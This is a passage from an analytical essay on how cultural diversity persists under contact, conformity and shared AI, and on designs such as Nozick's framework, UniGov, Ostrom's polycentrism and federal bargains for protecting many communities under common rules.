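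Contact across a border can erase cultural differences, just as random changes can. *Cultural commons and cultural evolution* (2010) shows that the cultural borders in Axelrod's model disappear if people with nothing in common have even a tiny chance of interacting. Real strangers do interact, to trade or out of curiosity. Diversity lasts much better in the model of *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), where people respond to several neighbours together instead of copying one at a time. One person who deviates then has little effect, because the combined influence of his neighbours brings him back to the group's culture.

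### Which conventions survive mistakes?

People also depart from conventions by mistake or out of curiosity. Young showed in the 1990s that if these departures are rare and random, a society will spend nearly all its time, in the very long run, in the convention that takes the most departures to overturn.

Suppose everyone in a community keeps left, although they would benefit twice as much if they all kept right. Each day, people choose the best response to what the others did the day before, but each has an independent 5 per cent chance of taking the wrong side. If more than a third of them keep right on the same day, keeping right becomes the best choice and everyone changes. To return to the left, more than two thirds would have to take the wrong side on the same day.

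| Size of community | Average wait before it leaves the left | Average wait before it leaves the right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | about 3 years | about 33,000 years |
| 100 people | about 20 million billion years | far longer still |

The community of ten will keep right almost all the time. In theory, so will the community of a hundred, but if it starts on the left, it will probably stay there for more than a million times the age of the universe. Young's result is therefore of little use for predicting which conventions large, well-mixed societies will have in any period that matters to us.

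Change is much faster when people deal mainly with a few others. Morris describes Young's finding that a convention can take over quickly wherever everyone belongs to a small, close-knit group, even if the groups have no contact. If the hundred people lived in ten separate groups of ten, each group would switch after about three years on average. Small, isolated communities could all end up with the same convention without copying anyone. They would stay different only if the available conventions were about equally hard to overturn, as left and right are when neither has an advantage.

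A worse convention can outlast a better one. In the stag hunt, suppose a shared stag is worth 1.5 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1. Hunting stag is then the better choice only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to join in. It takes fewer mistakes to move people from stag to hare than from hare to stag, so in the long run they hunt hare, although everyone would prefer to hunt stag together.

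### Migrants and majorities

Biologists have a simple model of how much movement it takes to make populations alike. In Sewall Wright's island model, each island has *N* breeding individuals, and a share *m* of them arrives from elsewhere in each generation. Chance makes some genes more common on one island than another, while migration mixes them again. The share of all genetic variation that lies between islands is approximately

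1/(1 + 4*Nm*).

*Nm* is the number of migrants per generation. With one migrant every ten generations, about 71 per cent of the variation is between islands. With one every generation the figure is 20 per cent, and with ten it is about 2 per cent. Island size doesn't matter, because a larger island drifts more slowly but each migrant is also a smaller share of its population.

The formula applies to genes that bring no advantage or disadvantage. The closest cultural equivalents are things like tunes or pottery patterns that children copy from anyone they happen to meet. If all customs spread this way, a handful of migrants would be enough to make most societies similar.

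But people often copy the majority. Suppose two communities are the same size, and at first everyone in one has custom A and everyone in the other has custom B. Each young person observes three adults at random and adopts the custom that at least two of them have. The table shows how many people in each community still have its original custom under this rule, and under a rule where each young person copies one adult at random.

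| Share of observed adults from the other community | Copying one adult, after ten generations | Following the majority of three, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 99% |
| 10% | 55% | 94% |
| 15% | 51% | One custom takes over both communities |

Without conformity, both communities would eventually be half A and half B, however little contact they had. With conformity, they stay different as long as fewer than an eighth of the adults whom young people observe are from the other community. Above that share, any slight imbalance moves both communities towards the same custom. A community of 1,000 adults could therefore include more than a hundred foreigners and stay different, whereas one migrant per generation is enough to limit genetic differences.

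Conformity suppresses good ideas along with foreign ones. If a tenth of a community tries something new and each young person copies the majority of three people chosen at random, less than 3 per cent of the next generation will adopt it. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* concludes that groups may preserve global diversity by discouraging experiments among their own members. A world of conformist communities could therefore have many ways of life and still be slow to find better ones. Conformity would also harm people who don't fit in, unless they could move to a community that suited them.

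### Room for more than one

Ecologists ask a similar question about species that compete for food and space. Peter Chesson's condition for two of them to coexist is that each must limit itself more than it limits the other. Suppose that an island has fishers and herders, and that each group grows at its maximum rate multiplied by

- 1 − 0.001 × fishers − 0.0004 × herders, for the fishers
- 1 − 0.001 × herders − 0.0004 × fishers, for the herders.

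Fishers compete mainly with other fishers, and their population stops growing at a thousand. If a few herders arrive then, their population can still grow at 60 per cent of its maximum rate, because most of the pasture is free. The island ends up with about 714 of each, whichever group arrives first.

Now suppose each group harms the other more than itself, so that 0.0012 replaces 0.0004. The first herders to arrive among a thousand fishers would disappear, as would the first fishers to arrive among a thousand herders. Whichever group came first would keep the island, much as an early lead decides the contest in Arthur's model.

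Arthur describes two cotton-spinning machines that coexisted, the ring and the older mule. The ring was more efficient but could handle only a narrower range of cotton. Manufacturers had access to different kinds of cotton, so both machines stayed in use into the 1920s. *Cultural commons and cultural evolution* argues that Axelrod's model lacks such niches, because every place on his grid is alike and no culture suits one place better than another.

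Separate niches protect differences even when people live side by side. A lone herder among fishers benefits from being rare because no one else uses the grass, whereas someone who drives on the left when everyone else drives on the right will soon crash. Conventions therefore need some separation to coexist, but occupations and ways of using land may not. But niches can disappear. If a new technology let fishers run the pastures better than herders did, the two groups would compete for everything and one might vanish.

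### Cheap communication, translation and shared AI

The table ranks these mechanisms by how well they would probably survive cheap communication, automatic translation and widely shared AI. The order is a judgement based on the models, since nobody has tested all the mechanisms against each other. Stopping an invader takes a strong defence, which none of them provides. Communities may have to maintain some of the mechanisms through laws and agreements.

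| Mechanism | With cheap communication and translation | With one AI system that everyone uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate niches | Survives, because it never depended on distance | Weakens if the AI makes one group best at everything |
| 2. Conformity to a local majority | Survives while outsiders are a small minority of the people whom the young copy | Can fail if the AI gives the same advice everywhere |
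| 3. Mostly internal contacts | Weakens as people gain foreign contacts | Weakens further if the AI changes many people's habits at once |
| 4. Isolation and chance | Fails with only a few migrants or their online equivalent | Fails |
| 5. Having nothing in common | Fails once strangers can talk | Fails, because everyone has at least the AI in common |

Translation has two opposite effects on the third mechanism. It gives people more foreign contacts but makes matching them less important. Suppose that 60 per cent of a woman's contacts speak another language, and that a conversation is worth 1 in a shared language and 0 otherwise. If she can use only one language, she gets 0.4 by keeping her own and 0.6 by switching to theirs. If a translation app makes conversations without a shared language worth 0.9, she gets 0.94 by keeping her language and 0.96 by switching. The gain from switching falls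 from 0.2 to 0.02, which is probably less than the trouble of learning the language.

There is some evidence that machine translation reduces the need to learn foreign languages. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes reported in 2025 that American employers' demand for foreign-language skills grew more slowly in areas where people used Google Translate more. Translation may therefore help small languages survive. But it also gives their speakers access to foreign films, arguments and fashions, so a community could keep its language and still lose most of its other differences.

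AI can also directly push people towards one writing style. In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha published an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals. When an AI suggested words as they typed, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. The experiment measured an immediate effect on short English texts, so it doesn't show whether people's customs would change over the years. Using language models from several companies might not do much to preserve differences, because these models already give similar answers to open-ended questions.

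The majority-of-three rule gives an idea of how much influence a shared AI would need to displace a custom. Suppose that everyone in a community has custom B, and that an AI that always recommends A replaces some of the adults whom young people observe. If the AI provides a tenth of all the examples, about 93 per cent of people keep custom B. If it provides more than a ninth, custom B disappears. Real people don't follow so simple a rule, but conformity could seem to protect a custom until shortly before it collapsed. The AI's recommendations would not have to be forceful, either. In simulations that add mass media to Axelrod's model, even weak messages make cultures more alike, and only strong ones increase diversity.

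A shared AI could also remove the protection that large communities get from their size. Among the hundred drivers, the long wait depended on people making mistakes independently. If 40 of them followed the same AI and an update made it tell them all to keep right, the convention would change the next day. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, warn that introducing a powerful AI can tip a society into another equilibrium, possibly a worse one that is hard to leave. They add that developers can change an AI within days, while laws and habits take months or years to adapt. In one of their hypothetical examples, radiologists learn from an AI, the AI learns from the radiologists' approval, and the range of diagnoses gradually narrows. They also cite real cases, such as recommendation algorithms that keep users engaged but increase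 polarization as a side effect.

An AI that followed local customs would help preserve them, because it would act as one more member of the local majority. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) recommend adapting AI to each community and dividing authority over it among many centres. They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics, and want AI developers to treat lasting disagreement as normal.

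The proposal has not been tested, and it has two weaknesses. Communities could have AIs with different manners that all run on the same model, so the differences might be shallow and a hidden flaw in that model could affect everyone. An AI that always sided with the local majority would also make life harder for dissenters, who are often the first to notice that a custom is harmful. The AI could reduce this second problem by following local customs by default but telling people how other communities live when they ask.

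## Can common rules protect many communities without a single ruler?

Local customs can survive contact with neighbours, but they can't stop an army, and they can trap people who would rather live differently. Some writers have therefore designed worlds where many communities live by their own rules under a few common ones, which mostly forbid conquest and let people leave. The designs differ on who enforces the common rules and what happens to people who have the right to leave but can't.

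### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick set out the best-known design in *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists more than thirty people, including Socrates, Moses, Picasso, Henry Ford and Emma Goldman, and asks what single society would be best for all of them. It would have to be urban or rural, rich or austere, devout or secular, and Nozick finds it incredible that one set of choices would suit everyone. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities of many kinds, and nobody may force a way of life on anyone else.

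This argument from differences can hold even if each person has a best life that isn't just a matter of taste. If these lives differ enough, no single community can provide them all. The argument would fail if one kind of community, such as a large and tolerant city, had room for every good life. Nozick adds that even if one society were best for everybody, nobody could design it from scratch. People would have to try many communities and leave or change the ones they disliked.

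The communities themselves don't have to be free. A commune could insist on equal sharing or ban certain books, because its members agreed to this when they joined. A central authority would stop communities from invading each other, settle their disputes and enforce the right to leave. Nozick says little about how to control this authority and refers readers to the literature on federations.

Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that people may stay in a community they dislike because they would lose too much by leaving. Suppose a woman values life in her own community at 50 and life in another at 80, but moving would mean losing family, friends and savings that she values at 40. She stays, and her community looks like a success. In 1970, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony in Manitoba, where members hold all property in common, had no right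 to a share of the colony's property. Under Nozick's framework, people could negotiate before joining for a payment they would receive if they left, but someone born in the colony never gets that chance.

### Children who can't leave

A closed community could teach its children a language nobody else speaks and tell them outsiders are evil. At 18 they would be legally free to leave, but they couldn't read a road sign or hold a job anywhere else. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* raises a similar case as an obvious objection to Nozick's framework.

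Nozick says someone must make sure children learn about the alternatives, but he sees that parents may have strong reasons to object, and he leaves the problem unsolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later came to think that a society should force people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights against interference. That would justify a ban on locking children in, but compulsory lessons about the outside world would be harder to justify unless keeping children ignorant counts as harming them.

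The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives a harsher answer in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as a sea of mutual toleration with many islands, each under its own authority. He starts from freedom of conscience and holds that people should be free to live with others who share their beliefs and to leave them. He doesn't think any authority should impose its view of justice on every island, and he accepts that some islands would leave children without schooling or ordinary medical care. He argues that a state with the power to correct all of them could commit the same wrongs on a much larger scale.

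This fear has some historical support. Canada's government and churches put about 150,000 Indigenous children into residential schools, largely to make them give up their parents' way of life, and thousands died there. But Kukathas's answer offers almost no protection to a child in a closed community, because his islands limit how far an injustice can spread while leaving the people who live with it to bear the harm.

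Scott Alexander's proposal would do the most for the child. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he imagines new islands where any group can found a colony. A united government, UniGov, sends a teacher to every community to tell children about the other communities. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and the capital accepts everybody. If a community tries to stop someone from leaving, UniGov attacks it.

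Even this class might not be enough, since it has to compete with everything else the child hears. It would also give UniGov great influence over what the world's children believed. Alexander himself doubts that the freedom to leave would discipline communities as well as his story suggests. Americans can move freely among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and friends where they are.

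In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Amish children normally learn English and some arithmetic, so they are much better prepared to leave than the children in the imagined community. Justice William Douglas still objected that the Court had heard from only one of the children. A common rule could require every community to teach a widely spoken language and basic skills, and to give anyone who leaves enough money to start again. Such a rule would interfere less than UniGov's lessons, but someone would still have to inspect the schools.

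### The guardian's dilemma

UniGov's other tasks are just as demanding. Alexander gives it an army, paid for by all the communities, to stop wars between them. It stops communities from harming others with pollution and blocks broadcasts that a community doesn't want to receive. It also taxes people who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

UniGov collects taxes, decides who may settle new land and can defeat any community that defies it, although Alexander says it does very little. These powers bring it very close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though many ways of life exist under it.

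All such designs face the same central dilemma as treaty bots. A guardian strong enough to stop conquest and find forbidden weapons could also take away the communities' freedom, and a weaker one would leave them exposed to each other.

One response is to give the guardian a very narrow job. Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* praises UniGov because its mandate is only to protect the right of exit, although Alexander also gives it several other jobs. A narrow mandate is useful only if someone can make the guardian obey it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and has no army, so few people fear that it will take over the world, but it also can't force a country to comply. After it reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, North Korea continued its nuclear programme, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested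 a bomb in 2006.

A second response is to make the guardian stronger than any one community but weaker than several together. Suppose ten communities have 10 units of armed force each, and the guardian has 25. The guardian can defeat a single attacker without help. If three communities attack together with 30 units, it needs help from at least one other. If the guardian becomes tyrannical, any three communities can resist it. James Madison made a similar calculation in the *Federalist Papers* in 1788 to reassure Americans about their proposed federal government. He estimated that the government could support an army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, who would face a militia of nearly half a million.

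This works only if force is spread fairly evenly. If one community had 60 of the 100 units, a guardian able to defeat it would need more than 60, and the other nine communities, with 40 between them, couldn't restrain that guardian. The communities also have to notice the danger and act together. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, but an army of machines run by advanced AI might obey whoever controlled it. If a small group could build a weapon that kills billions, the guardian might have to watch everyone.

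### Many overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources without a single owner or close control by the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by counting cows. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements like Törbel's with ones that failed, and identified eight principles that the long-lasting ones shared. The second column of the table covers what would happen to each principle among world powers.

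| Ostrom's design principle | Difficulty among world powers |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Viruses, smoke and software cross borders |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | A ban on a weapon has to be the same everywhere |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | A government may not speak for its people |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | States can hide weapons from inspectors |
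| 5. Penalties start small and increase | The first offence may be a catastrophe |
| 6. Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | A powerful state can ignore the ruling |
| 7. Higher authorities let users organise themselves | There is no higher authority |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers | The top layer faces the guardian's dilemma |

Ostrom called a system polycentric if it has many centres of authority that are formally independent but share some responsibilities. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared American police departments and found that small ones often served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones. Some services, such as crime laboratories, worked better when several departments shared them. A polycentric world could similarly have one body to watch for pandemics, another to inspect weapons and regional courts to hear complaints, without any of them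 controlling the others. If the village council ignored a child, a doctor or a court elsewhere might still help.

Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that the evidence mostly supported Ostrom's eight principles. But these studies dealt largely with fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation in fairly small communities. Users could often watch each other, and a village could recover from one season of cheating. A state also usually stopped one village from conquering the next. Ostrom's work is strong evidence that people can cooperate without a ruler giving every order, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent a war between nuclear powers this way.

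### Why keep a federal bargain?

Federations offer closer evidence because they divide power between a central government and member states that could sometimes fight it. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that federations begin as bargains, usually about defence. Some leaders want more territory but can't or won't conquer it, and others give up some independence for protection against a foreign threat or a share in future conquests. A world federation would have no foreign enemy, so it would need another shared danger, perhaps engineered pandemics or rogue AI.

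The threat may pass, though, so the members also need reasons to keep the bargain. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast argue that the centre has to be strong enough to stop members from cheating one another, but not so strong that they can't stop it from robbing them.

Suppose two provinces each gain 8 a year from their federation. The centre then takes 3 from one, gives 1 to the other to keep it quiet and keeps the rest. Resistance succeeds only if both provinces take part, and costs each of them 1. This year, the favoured province gets 9 if it stays quiet and 7 if it helps its neighbour. But if the provinces don't resist and the centre picks a victim at random every year, each will average only (5 + 9)/2 = 7. If successful resistance deters the centre for good, both will get 8. By resisting, the favoured province gives up 2 this year and gains 1 in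 every later year, so resisting is worthwhile if the federation will last more than two further years. A constitution helps by setting clear limits on the centre, so that both provinces recognise the same act as a reason to resist.

The result changes if the favoured province knows it will never be the victim, because it then gets 9 every year by staying quiet. For the same reason, a federal bargain protects communities from conquest better than it protects the children inside them. Governments have a reason to oppose conquest because any of them might be invaded one day, but the leaders of other communities will never be children in the closed community.

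The Swiss federation has lasted since 1848. In 1847, seven Catholic cantons that had formed their own alliance fought the other cantons and lost. The war took less than a month and killed about a hundred people. The 1848 constitution gave the central government control of foreign policy, customs and coinage, and left schools, police and much taxation to the cantons. It also forbade the central government to keep a standing army, so its soldiers came from the cantons. Strong neighbours such as France and Austria gave the cantons a reason to stay together. Language and religion divided the cantons along different lines, so a canton that lost one dispute might be in the majority in the next.

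Swiss federal institutions have also protected people inside the cantons, though sometimes very slowly. The constitution has required free and compulsory primary schooling since 1874, which would have ruled out the worst version of the closed community. But women in Appenzell Innerrhoden couldn't vote on cantonal matters until the federal court ordered the canton to let them in 1990.

Yugoslavia's federation failed partly because one member gained too much control over the centre. Economic crisis and nationalism also drove the breakup. After Yugoslavia's ruler Josip Broz Tito died in 1980, an eight-member presidency represented the country's six republics and two autonomous provinces. By 1989, Serbia's leader Slobodan Milošević and his allies controlled four of the eight votes. Slovenia and Croatia could no longer rely on the centre to protect them, and they declared independence in 1991.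 The federal army, whose officers were mostly Serbs, first fought to hold the country together and then increasingly supported the Serbian side. The wars of the 1990s killed more than 100,000 people. The army's role shows that a force meant to protect every member can become dangerous by siding with one of them, even if it grows no stronger.

### Who would enforce the newer proposals?

Recent proposals bring AI into these older designs, and they rely on very different enforcers.

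Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt, stitched together by courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise even though people continue to disagree about basic values. People may obey a rule they dislike because they respect the court that made it, fear punishment, benefit from the system as a whole or are simply used to it. One of the paper's examples is the desegregation of American schools after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). President Eisenhower had to send paratroopers to Little Rock in 1957 so that nine Black students could attend their school. Within a country, a government with an army can enforce common rules when respect and habit fail. Great powers have no government above them, so the quilt describes life inside a state better than relations between states.

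*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing power among four kinds of actor: people, the state, enterprises and the more powerful AI systems. It counts these systems as actors because of what they do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, without claiming that AI is conscious. It maps five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and proposes checks and balances like those in a federal constitution. Existing courts, legislatures and regulators would have to enforce most of this, and the proposals explicitly assume liberal democracies with market economies. They could help stop one company from dominating a country, but they wouldn't stop a foreign dictatorship. It's also doubtful that an AI can check the power of the company that trains it and can switch it off.

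Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised technology, relies more on software. She argues that multipolar AI deserves more attention, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is safer. She recommends systems that give each part only the access it needs for its task, much as sandboxing does. Personal AIs could also negotiate agreements for their owners and check that the other side will keep its word. Secure code can enforce some rules without a ruler, because a program that lacks permission to open a file can't open it, whoever gives the order. But code can't prevent a missile strike, and a parent who controls a child's computer can also block the child's AI.

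*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes how a world of many utopias could fail. The outcome depends on how well communities pass on their way of life and how easily people and ideas cross their borders.

| | Open borders | Closed borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Communities pass on their way of life** | Many different communities that people can choose between | Good and bad communities that nobody can leave |
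| **Communities lose their way of life** | One culture takes over everywhere | Stagnation, with no outside influence to end it |

Aaron Aggarwal's article explains that closed borders and information filters protect a community from being absorbed, but also trap its members and keep out ideas that might correct its mistakes. The community could truthfully claim that it needed these barriers to survive. The solution would be a selective barrier. For example, a community might be allowed to block mass propaganda but not a teenager's call to a relative outside. Nobody knows whether such barriers would work against highly persuasive AI.

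Ramsahoye relies mainly on a democratic world federation to enforce the rules. It would guarantee the right to leave, help people found new communities and contain cultures that try to take over others. If defences against propaganda proved too weak, Ramsahoye says, the federation might have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. That would require so much power that the federation would be a singleton, even if it were elected. It would also be hard to decide which cultures were expansionist. Nozick separates "missionary" utopians, who want to persuade everyone to join them, from "imperialistic" ones, who would use force. His framework allows missionaries, but AI propaganda tailored to each listener's weaknesses would blur the line between persuasion and force.

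Ramsahoye would prefer an arrangement that enforces itself, where every community does better by keeping the common rules than by seizing territory or closing its borders. Communities of similar strength might well refrain from conquest, since each could lose a war. Self-interest is less likely to protect the right to leave, because a ruler who keeps people in also keeps their labour and taxes, and the people who would gain from an open border cannot open it.
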